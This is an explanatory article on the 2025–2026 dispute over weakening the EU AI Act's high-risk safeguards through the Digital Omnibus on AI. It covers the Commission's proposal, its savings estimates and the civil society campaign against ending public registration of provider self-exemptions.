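# Civil society opposition to the 2026 weakening of the EU AI Act's high-risk safeguards

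## What the AI Act requires of high-risk AI systems, and how EU law is changed

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were due to start applying in stages over the next three years. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk AI systems, which companies may put on the EU market only if they meet duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. On 19 November 2025, before those duties had begun to apply, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus. Digital rights groups, consumer organisations, doctors and public equality bodies opposed the proposal, arguing that it would weaken the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce public transparency. The European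 Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, changed the proposal and made it law on 8 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act regulates AI according to the harm it can do. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and requires some other systems, for instance chatbots, to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain conditions, and the classification doesn't mean that a system is of poor quality. In *High-risk AI systems*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sees large potential for added value in these systems, and explains that the conditions apply because people use them in regulated products and in sensitive areas of life. Classification depends on a system's intended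 purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing, and migration. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of software that sorts CVs for a recruiter. The annex covers only particular uses within each area. For example, it includes systems that score people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. Under Article 6(3), a provider can also decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk even though the use is listed, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The 2024 text required such a provider to record its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database.

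The other way an AI system can be high-risk is through Annex I, which lists 20 EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and cars. Under Article 6(1), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles. Even if its maker built it only to run the lift efficiently, it is a safety component under the 2024 definition because a fault could injure someone. An AI system that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of the annex, but they apply to those in Section B, such as cars, only through the products' own laws.

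### What providers and deployers must do

The Act splits the work between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. With hiring software, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who must:

- identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse it could reasonably foresee, and keep reviewing and reducing them throughout the system's life;
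- train and test the system on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination;
- write technical documentation that would let an authority judge whether the system complies, and keep it for ten years;
- build the system so that it logs events automatically and so that a person can interpret its output, overrule it or stop it;
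- tell deployers how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could make it dangerous;
- run a quality management system covering all of this, and after sale monitor the system, report serious incidents and fix or withdraw anything that does not comply.

Before selling the system, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, as it stands in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas do this themselves, with no outside body involved. Biometric systems are the exception, but even their providers may choose to do the check themselves if they have applied the official technical standards. Employers can therefore start using a CV-sorting tool that nobody outside the provider has examined. Public registration and the authorities' access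 to documents are then the main ways for anyone else to find a mistake, which explains a good deal of the later dispute.

Deployers have lighter duties, laid out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using the system and alert the authorities if it appears to present a risk. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use an unregistered system if the Act requires it to be in the EU database.

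Some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using an Annex III system. *Article 27* of the AI Act applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems and can order corrections.

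Many deployers do not have to do the assessment, including ordinary private employers that buy CV-sorting software and all deployers of Annex I systems or of AI in critical infrastructure. Organisations that are covered may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one that the provider made.

### The original dates and the wait for standards

Article 113 of the 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, which applied to Annex III systems, and 2 August 2027 as the date for Annex I systems. The dates are now 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. The bans have applied since February 2025.

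Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 was exempt from the duties unless its design changed significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities had to comply even without such a change, but only by 2 August 2030. If the 2026 cut-off moves along with the date the duties start, a delay lets more systems enter the market under the old conditions, some of them permanently.

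Companies' main argument for more time was the lack of harmonised standards. The Act's requirements are broad. A system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and the risk that remains after precautions must be "acceptable". A harmonised standard is a technical document that turns such words into procedures and tests. Using one is voluntary, but under Article 40 a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Without a standard, the provider has to devise its own solution, document it in detail, and accept that an authority may later disagree. Providers of biometric systems also face higher costs without a standard, because they lose the option of assessing their systems themselves.

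*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. It describes harmonised standards as the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act. Because the interviewees are the firms that would bear the costs, they are well placed to explain what compliance requires, but less well placed to judge whether the public can safely wait for the Act's safeguards.

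The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, drafts the standards. According to a presentation among the papers of the Council of the EU, the first standards were expected in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, but the duties were due to apply in August. The presentation gave three reasons for the delay: the subject is technically complex and new, agreement among many interests takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, which lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well at the Enquiry, the stage when national members and other interested parties comment. Any comments then have to wait for the next version, so the faster process disadvantages people who find fault with the first one.

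A finished standard has no legal effect on its own. The European Commission reviews it against the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains, and the standard brings a presumption of conformity only once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the adoption date of the quality management standard, EN 18286, and 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect, about ten weeks after the duties were originally meant to start.

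The standards were late. Recital 2 of the 2026 law, one of the numbered paragraphs in which the European Union gives its reasons, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to that delay and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and assessment bodies. But the 2024 text never made the duties conditional on standards. If standards were late and the Commission expected none within a reasonable time, Article 41 allowed it to write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. Missing standards made compliance harder and less certain, though not impossible, and how much delay that justified was open to argument.

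### How the EU amends a law

Amending an EU regulation takes the same steps as making one. The Commission writes a proposal and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which must agree on a single text. Advisory bodies and the data protection authorities give opinions during the process, but the lawmakers do not have to follow them.

In Parliament, one or more committees handle a legislative proposal. A member called the rapporteur drafts a report with amendments, other members propose their own, and the committee votes. The full Parliament, or plenary, then approves a negotiating position. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the first of these steps for the AI Omnibus. Two committees shared the proposal, one for the internal market and consumers and one for civil liberties, and each appointed a rapporteur: Arba Kokalari, a Swedish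 member of the centre-right EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe. The committees adopted their joint report on 18 March 2026, and the plenary approved its position on 26 March. The national governments had already agreed on their negotiating position, the Council's mandate, on 13 March.

Once Parliament and the Council have each adopted a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation over the final wording. Parliament and the Council then each vote on the agreed text, and the law takes effect after publication in the Official Journal. Outsiders therefore have to do most of their work before the trilogue, by answering consultations, persuading committee members to propose amendments and lobbying national governments. After it begins, they depend on leaks and sympathetic negotiators.

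The original duties for Annex III systems would begin to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment was in force by then. Niestadt noted in March that this put lawmakers under significant time pressure. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline.

In EU usage, an omnibus is a proposal that amends several existing laws at once to simplify them. The Commission published two digital omnibuses on the same day. The AI Omnibus amended the AI Act and, in small ways, a regulation on civil aviation. The Data Omnibus would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other data laws. In February 2025 the Commission had said its simplification drive aimed to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping high standards, and that September Parliament insisted that simplification must not weaken digital rights or consumer protection. Recital 2 of the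 2026 law repeats the promise of easier compliance "without reducing the level of protection". Campaigners held the Commission to that promise, and most of their objections were that a particular change removed a safeguard while being presented as a cut to paperwork.

### The campaigners and their funding

Eight organisations recur throughout the dispute:

- EDRi, short for European Digital Rights, is a network of digital rights groups from across Europe.
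- Access Now is an international organisation that campaigns for human rights online.
- Amnesty International follows the file through its technology programme, Amnesty Tech, whose adviser Joshua Franco called the Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems "already weak" before any amendment.
- CDT Europe, the European arm of the Centre for Democracy & Technology, publishes legal analysis of EU digital policy.
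- BEUC speaks for national consumer organisations and argued that the digital omnibus proposals went far beyond targeted changes.
- CPME, the Standing Committee of European Doctors, represents national medical associations.
- Equinet is the network of Europe's national equality bodies, which deal with discrimination.
- ENNHRI is the network of Europe's national human rights institutions.

Equinet and ENNHRI differ from the usual campaign groups because their members are public bodies that states set up by law. Their objections therefore came from inside the system of public oversight.

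Much of the non-governmental work depends on philanthropy. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and gives it to public interest groups. The European AI Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a briefing for other donors, reports that €13.6 million from 20 funders has gone to organisations in 27 countries since 2020. The fund's grantees include EDRi, Access Now and CDT Europe. The fund also commissioned a legal analysis of the AI Act to help groups plan their response to the omnibus. A member of EDRi's staff contributed to the briefing.

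The briefing is an appeal for money, and its description of a small community with "scant resources" facing a rich industry lobby should be read with that in mind. The fund overstates at least one point when it writes that small and medium-sized companies are already exempt from many of the Act's obligations. The 2024 text mostly gives them simpler paperwork and holds them to the same level of protection. The fund accepts that there is a legitimate case that EU technology rules are complex, overlapping and difficult to comply with, but argues that the Commission's changes failed to fix this and also weakened public protection.

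## July 2025 to January 2026: the Commission's proposal and the dispute over how it was made

The campaign against amending the AI Act began four months before the Commission made its proposal. In June 2025 Poland, which then held the Council presidency, suggested a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that would suspend parts of the Act. Fifty European business leaders, including senior figures from Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips, made a similar request in an open letter that summer. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they warned that unclear and overlapping EU rules were putting Europe's AI ambitions at risk.

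EDRi, BEUC, CDT Europe and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) drafted an opposing letter, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). The letter, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), went to three European commissioners on 9 July with 52 signatories: 43 organisations and nine individual experts. The signatories welcomed efforts to make EU digital law clearer and more coherent, but wanted the Commission to enforce the AI Act as it stood. They also asked it to set up the Advisory Forum, the body through which Article 67 of the Act gives civil society a formal say in how the law is applied. If the Commission proposed changes anyway, they wanted a comprehensive impact assessment and an inclusive public consultation first, so it knew what procedure its critics expected well before it chose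 one.

The signatories also argued that industry should not benefit from the late standards, because companies were mainly responsible for the delay. They based this on research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory into corporate influence on standard-setting. But companies can dominate a committee without slowing it down, and the reasons given in the Council presentation, such as the drafters' inexperience, would explain most of the delay without any bad faith.

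### The November statement and the number of signatories

Opposition grew in the autumn and extended beyond AI. On 9 September, 470 organisations called for an end to the EU's whole deregulation agenda, as Wahl reported in *Civil Society Calls for Halt to Deregulation Wave* (2025). In November, shortly before the proposal, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions signed a joint statement, Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*. They predicted "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and told the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act, the GDPR or the rules on tracking people's devices.

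The signatories were reacting to press reports about a text they had not officially seen. They wrote mostly about privacy law. On AI, they objected that the Commission would remove safeguards against unsafe and discriminatory systems, delay penalties, and let providers exempt themselves in secret.

Later documents give a different total. In April 2026, Amnesty International's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* said that "over 133 civil society organisations and leading experts" had asked the Commission not to reopen the law. The signature lists show 52 signatories for July and 127 for November. Thirty-three organisations signed both, so the combined total is 137 organisations and nine individuals. "Over 133" is therefore accurate only for the two documents combined.

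### The Commission's case

The Commission gave two practical reasons for acting. CEN and CENELEC had missed their 31 August 2025 deadline for the standards, and many member states had missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Those authorities also approve the outside bodies that assess certain products. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, explains that without enough approved bodies, a manufacturer may have to wait or pay for an assessment in another country.

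The political reason was competitiveness. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the Commission on why the EU economy was falling behind. Niestadt quotes his warning that excessive regulatory burdens can put EU companies at a disadvantage, and notes that he asked for special consideration for small and medium-sized firms. In October 2025 the heads of national governments urged the Commission to propose ambitious simplification packages, including one on digital law. The Commission was therefore doing what governments had asked, whatever technology companies also wanted.

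The consultations gave it some support. In one, 77.5% of the companies that develop AI named missing standards and guidance as their main obstacle. But the staff document records that respondents of all kinds opposed a significant overhaul of the Act, and that many small companies asked for guidance, practical tools and subsidised assessments rather than legal changes.

### What the Commission proposed

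The proposal of 19 November went well beyond a new timetable. These were its main changes:

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 for Annex III; 2 August 2027 for Annex I | Six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are ready; at the latest 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
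| AI literacy | Providers and deployers must ensure that staff understand AI well enough | The Commission and member states encourage companies to train staff |
| Self-exemptions | Provider enters them in the public register | No entry; provider keeps a written assessment that authorities may request |
| Sensitive personal data for finding and correcting bias | Exceptionally open to providers of high-risk systems | Exceptionally open to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
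| Small mid-caps | Same rules as large companies | Simpler documentation and gentler treatment in fines, as for SMEs |
| Supervision | Mostly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model, and those in very large platforms and search engines |
| Monitoring after sale | The Commission prescribes a template for the monitoring plan | Voluntary guidance |
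| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Six more months for systems already on the market by then |
| Testing | Real-world testing for Annex III systems | Also for Annex I systems, plus an EU-level "sandbox", a supervised test environment |

Unlike the rest, the literacy duty had applied since February 2025 and covered every provider and deployer, however harmless the system. Parliament and the Council had added it during the original negotiations, so nobody had estimated its cost beforehand. The Commission argued that a single duty could not suit both a bakery and a bank, and that companies could not tell what counted as "sufficient" literacy. It kept the separate rule that deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to trained and competent people.

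ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) nevertheless warned that staff with weaker training may lack the skill or confidence to challenge a system's decision, for instance on a welfare claim. The oversight rule addresses part of this concern, but it covers only high-risk systems and would take effect later, along with the other high-risk duties.

### The savings and how the Commission calculated them

The whole digital package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025). Its estimate for the AI Omnibus was up to €429.5 million a year for businesses, made up of four sums:

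- Ending the literacy duty would save €222.75 million. The Commission took the roughly 222,750 companies with ten or more employees that use AI, and assumed that the duty cost each of them €1,000 a year.
- The later start for high-risk duties would save between €68 million and €204 million. In its original impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission had put compliance at €100 million to €500 million a year and verification at about €100 million. It now assumed that missing standards would add 34%.
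- Simpler documentation for small mid-caps would save €2.5 million, as 1,250 companies would each save a quarter of an €8,000 cost.
- Dropping the registration of self-exemptions would save €148,500, or €100 for each of 1,485 companies.

The proposal itself gives a slightly higher maximum, €433.2 million, because it includes €3.7 million that public authorities would save if the AI Office took over some of their supervision.

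More than half of the maximum depends on the €1,000 figure, for which the Commission had very little evidence. In its survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, 36% of respondents put the yearly cost of the literacy duty between zero and €10,000, and some put it far higher. Officials then used their judgement to lower the average, because large firms were overrepresented and many companies would train their staff anyway. Both adjustments are sensible, but neither leads specifically to €1,000. If the true figure were €500, the saving would fall by €111 million.

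The 34% comes from the same survey, which had 44 responses. On this question, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50 to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure. Those percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered, so at most 18 companies supplied a number. The average is 34% if one counts the top group at 80%, the other two at their midpoints, and the companies that gave no figure at zero. Counting those companies at zero probably makes the estimate too low. On the other hand, the companies were guessing at costs they had not yet incurred, and had an interest in the answer. The Commission also lists this saving as recurring, although it can last only as long as the standards are missing.

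A larger problem is that the Commission counted savings without counting costs, as *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, points out. Authorities may spend more on enforcement if they have no register to consult. Governments will have to pay for the training they are supposed to promote. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already spent money and may have to spend more to adapt to the new rules. Under the Commission's own guidance, an estimate of cost savings should come with an assessment of benefits and indirect costs, so that savings do not reduce what the regulation achieves.

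The total also leaves out any losses the delay causes to the people whom the high-risk duties protect, such as a job applicant whom a faulty CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects in early 2027. Those losses would be hard to put a price on, but the Commission could have estimated how many people such systems would affect in the extra months.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the AI Omnibus, although it usually does one to compare the likely effects of different policies before choosing one. In the explanatory memorandum to the proposal, it wrote that the amendments were "technical in nature" and would help carry out rules that politicians had already agreed. It saw no policy options that it could meaningfully test and compare.

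According to Niestadt's briefing, the Commission's better regulation toolbox, its manual for preparing laws, requires an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact, and whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options. The briefing also cites an agreement among the EU institutions that initiatives in the Commission's work programme should have one "as a general rule". In September 2025 Parliament asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal.

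It is hard to see why these rules would not apply to the AI Omnibus. The Commission had announced the digital omnibus in its 2025 work programme. The proposal postponed what the staff document describes as the most comprehensive body of rules in the Act. The Commission also had options to compare, several of which companies had suggested in the consultation: a year without penalties, a postponement of 6 to 24 months, or different starting dates for different industries. It could also have moved the dates without changing the training and registration duties.

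In its defence, the Commission said that the staff document explained its reasoning, reported stakeholders' views and built on the original impact assessment. The Delors Centre dismisses that document as a one-sided analysis of savings, which is slightly unfair, because officials did consider fundamental rights, though only in a single paragraph. They acknowledged that a later start could delay the Act's benefits for those rights, but concluded that the delay was proportionate because the rules might be unworkable or extremely costly without standards. That is a reasonable policy argument, but it does not fit well with the claim that the changes were merely technical, or with the memorandum, in which the Commission told lawmakers that it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights.

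The best excuse for skipping the assessment was probably lack of time. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline eleven months before the high-risk duties were due to begin, and even without a full assessment the amending law was published only just in time. But this explains only why the Commission rushed the change to the timetable. The other changes could have waited for the "digital fitness check", a wider review of EU digital law that the Commission launched on the same day as the proposal.

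The Delors Centre thinks the lack of an impact assessment leaves the omnibus open to legal challenge. It says the EU's Court of Justice does not always demand a formal assessment, but lawmakers must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate.

Civil society groups had already complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission prepared three other proposals without impact assessments, including an earlier omnibus on corporate sustainability. The Delors Centre reports a preliminary finding of maladministration in the sustainability case. The Ombudsman issued that finding in a recommendation on 25 November 2025, six days after the AI proposal, and closed the case on 23 June 2026 with the outcome "no further inquiries justified", according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman analysing Commission reply in inquiry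 related to omnibus package* (2025). The Commission had pleaded urgency in those cases, but for the AI Omnibus it argued that the changes were technical. The finding therefore supports the critics' general complaint but does not settle the dispute over the AI Omnibus.

### Who the Commission consulted

The Commission consulted more than once. In the spring of 2025 it held a public consultation on its strategy for increasing the use of AI, with questions about difficulties in applying the Act. In the autumn it ran a call for evidence, a panel of small companies, the survey of early adopters and a "reality check" (a meeting with stakeholders about practical problems). After publishing the proposal it took further comments until 20 January 2026, as Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė note in *A Digital Omnibus* (2026), a study for Parliament's internal market committee.

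The call for evidence was the main chance to comment before the text existed. It ran from 16 September to 14 October and covered topics as varied as cookie banners and cybersecurity. Companies and business associations sent 63% of the 512 responses, while NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations together sent 13%. The Commission published the proposal 36 days after the call closed.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a network of 21 national groups, took part but called the process "little more than a box-ticking exercise" in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025). It also noted that the Commission had reportedly ruled out a "stop the clock" delay as late as September. Groups answering the call could therefore reasonably have believed that the delay, the largest change, would not be proposed.

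ECNL objected that the Commission invited mainly private companies to its reality checks and did not consult the Advisory Forum. The Commission had still not set up the forum in May 2026, nearly two years after more than 30 organisations sent it recommendations on how the forum should work. The complaint about the forum is one of the stronger ones, because the Act provides for the forum and it was up to the Commission to create it.

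The staff document reports that almost all the NGOs that replied to the open call opposed a delay. The imbalance in responses to such a call partly reflects which organisations have the staff to answer it. The bias is clearer in the survey and the small-business panel, in which only companies took part. The survey supplied the numbers behind the largest savings. The Commission did not similarly survey workers, patients or benefit claimants to find out how a later start could harm them.

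### Support from industry and mixed verdicts from experts

Industry groups mostly welcomed the proposal, though they disagreed about its details. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, called several of the changes "meaningful steps". Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, supported the changes to literacy and registration but wanted the high-risk duties to apply only a full year after the standards were ready. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, also wanted the start date tied to standards and official guidance.

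CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. Under the Commission's mechanism, a company could not plan for the deadline because it depended on a future Commission decision. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė made the same point, although they accepted that linking the duties to readiness might reflect reality better.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in January 2026 that large technology companies had shaped the proposal, which they called an unprecedented attack on digital rights. The Delors Centre cites their comparison of the text with those companies' lobbying positions. The resemblance does not prove influence, since many governments had asked for some of the same changes, including more supervision by the AI Office. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, called the omnibus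 a step forward but warned the Commission against giving foreign incumbents new advantages.

Think tanks were divided. Daniel Schnurr of CERRE, a Brussels regulatory research centre, found the longer timeline reasonable and welcomed the expanded testing, but doubted that the Commission had an overall digital strategy. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, an economic policy think tank, criticised the slow process of writing guidelines for the Act and thought this process favoured established companies. If he is right, a delay does little for newcomers unless the Commission also changes how it writes the guidelines.

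Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė advised Parliament to separate measures that remove duplication from those that alter safeguards, and to demand a clearer justification and evidence for each major amendment. The AI Omnibus would remove duplication by letting an assessment body file one application instead of two, and few people objected to this. It would also alter safeguards through changes to staff training, sensitive data and registration. The EU's data protection authorities supported the proposal's general aim but asked lawmakers to limit or reject all three changes.

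## February 2026: the letter of sixty signatories on the public register

On 11 February 2026, 52 organisations and eight individual experts published a joint letter solely against ending the registration of self-exemptions. The Commission estimated that this change would save businesses €148,500 a year, the smallest of the four savings in its estimate. Registration was the only step that made a self-exemption visible to people outside the company, and the signatories feared that providers would opt out of the high-risk rules more freely without that visibility.

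### How a provider exempts its own system

Article 6(3) of the AI Act makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To use the exception, the provider must intend the system for at least one of four kinds of task. Recital 53 of the 2024 text gives examples:

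- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a draft;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result (for example, checking afterwards whether a teacher has marked inconsistently);
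- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or translating files.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exception. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants by how well they are likely to perform is therefore always high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The rule depends on the definition of personal data, which the Commission also proposed to change in the Data Omnibus.

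The provider applies these tests itself, and no authority has to approve the result. Under Article 6(4) it must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale, and show it to any national authority that asks. Under Article 49(2) it must also enter itself and the system in the EU database. In 2024 lawmakers required this entry to include:

- contact details for the provider and anyone acting for it;
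- the product's name, its intended purpose and whether it is still on the market;
- which of the four conditions the provider relies on;
- a short summary of the grounds for the exemption;
- the member states where the system is available.

A provider that exempts its system avoids the high-risk duties, and so do its customers. For example, the AI Act does not require an employer to tell job applicants that it uses an exempted tool.

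Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system, and can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. Providers who misclassified a system to avoid those rules face a fine. Under the same article, authorities must take the EU database into account when they decide what to check, so lawmakers intended the register for inspectors as well as the public.

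Article 49(4) already places systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The public register therefore does not show self-exemptions in some of the areas where campaigners worry most about AI.

### What the Commission wanted to delete, and why

Three amendments in the Commission's proposal would have ended registration for exempted systems, leaving only the internal assessment. Point 6 removed the reference to registration from Article 6(4), point 14 deleted Article 49(2), and point 32 deleted the list of information that providers had to enter.

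The Commission reasoned that these systems pose no significant risk, so making companies register them was a disproportionate burden. Some companies had asked for the change. On 14 October 2025, the last day of the call for evidence, the industry group EAIF (2025) recommended removing Article 49(2), listing it among provisions that "add burden without safety gain". Telecoms associations later supported the deletion.

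There is a reasonable case for this view. The Act does not make providers register other low-risk software, and a program that finds duplicate files is hardly more dangerous when the files are job applications. A company that abused the exemption would still risk a fine.

But the Commission assumes that the provider has classified its system correctly, which the register lets other people check. In the staff document behind the proposal, also among the papers of the Council of the EU, officials acknowledged that companies were unsure how to apply the high-risk classification, and promised guidelines. Some providers would therefore probably misclassify their systems in good faith, which is a reason to keep their decisions visible at least until the guidelines have been in use for a while.

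### Who signed the letter

The signatories wrote to members of the European Parliament, the national governments, and Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath. EDRi published its account of the letter on 11 February, two days before Parliament's deadline for amendments. EDRi wanted lawmakers to reject the whole AI Omnibus, but the letter asked only for the removal of points 6, 14 and 32. Groups that accepted other parts of the proposal could therefore sign it.

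Published descriptions of the signatories differ. The European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators* includes the full text and introduces it as a letter sent with "59 other organisations". That is wrong, because some of the sixty are individuals. The clearest list is in *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, and contains 52 organisations and eight individuals, most of them academics.

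Besides digital rights groups, the organisations include BEUC, the European Public Service Union, the European Environmental Bureau, the European Council of Autistic People and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. EDRi also mentions "independent public authorities", but only one signatory, Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, clearly fits that description.

Some accounts date a warning by "more than 60 organisations" to March 2026. This is probably the February letter, which had exactly sixty signatories, some of them individuals. The European Disability Forum had already miscounted those individuals as organisations, and Niestadt's March briefing mentions no other letter about registration. A separate statement in March remains possible.

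### The three harms the signatories predicted

First, the signatories expected that without a register, neither authorities nor anyone else could see how many companies had exempted themselves or whether the numbers differed suspiciously between countries. They gave an invented example of 3,000 exemptions in one member state and six in another. The larger number is about twice the Commission's maximum of 1,485 affected companies in the whole EU, though one company can have several exempted systems. A large gap between similar countries could still show that authorities were reading Article 6(3) differently, or that one of them was not checking at all.

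This was their most convincing prediction. The Commission's proposal let an authority request an assessment, but it would first have to know that the system existed and that its provider had claimed an exemption. The authority could find some cases through complaints, advertising or inspections of employers, but that would take more work than searching a database and would tend to miss products that nobody had complained about.

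The signatories also predicted that providers would have an incentive to opt out, and that careless companies could then undercut responsible ones. Commission officials put the theoretical maximum cost of complying with the high-risk rules at about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. A company that exempts itself avoids these costs whether or not it has to register. Registering costs €100, which is too little to discourage anyone, so any deterrent effect comes from the risk that an authority, a competitor or a journalist will read the entry. The strength of that effect is unknown, because no provider had yet had to register an exemption when the Commission proposed to end the duty.

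Finally, the signatories wrote that people affected by AI would lose the information they need to challenge an exemption. This is true for organisations that watch a whole market, such as trade unions or consumer groups, but less true for individuals. The register lists products and their providers, not the private employers or banks that use them, so a rejected job applicant would have to find out the software's name before the register could help.

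### The saving of €100 per company

The signatories cited the Commission's own estimate of the saving, €100 per company. They called this "severely disproportionate" to the damage and said it would do nothing for European competitiveness.

Officials had allowed 2.5 hours for a company to understand the requirements, register itself and upload the details of its systems. The average hourly labour cost in information services was €37.19 in 2020, which they rounded up to €40. They estimated the number of companies in four steps:

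1. About 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees use AI.
2. A third of those, or 74,250, also develop it.
3. A tenth of the developers, or 7,425, have systems in high-risk areas.
4. At most a fifth of these, or 1,485, could use the exemption.

Only the first step uses statistics on actual companies. The 10% is the midpoint of an earlier range for the share of AI applications that are high-risk, and the officials gave no source for the 20%. They called the result a maximum, but the starting figure leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which include many start-ups, and non-EU providers that sell in the EU. On the other hand, they counted the whole cost every year, although a company registers itself only once and needs a new entry only when it launches another exempted system.

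The estimate may also be too low for each company, because it covers the time needed to fill in a form with information the provider already has. A cautious company would probably ask a lawyer to check a public statement that regulators and competitors could later use against it, and an hour of legal advice can cost more than €100. Companies that objected to registration may have been more worried about this exposure than about the paperwork. The Commission did not make that argument, which would have been awkward because a public register is meant to expose companies to scrutiny.

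Even if the true saving were several times larger, it would be small compared with the possible cost to authorities. Divided among 27 member states, €148,500 is €5,500 each. Elsewhere in the same document, the Commission valued an official's time at €30 an hour, so €5,500 pays for about 183 hours, or 23 working days. If the lack of a register made each country's authorities spend more than 23 extra days a year searching, the change would cost the public more than it saved companies. The Commission did no impact assessment and never estimated this cost.

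### The data protection authorities and the EESC

The signatories had support from two public bodies: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two had adopted a joint opinion on the AI Omnibus on 20 January. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) said that simpler administration must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

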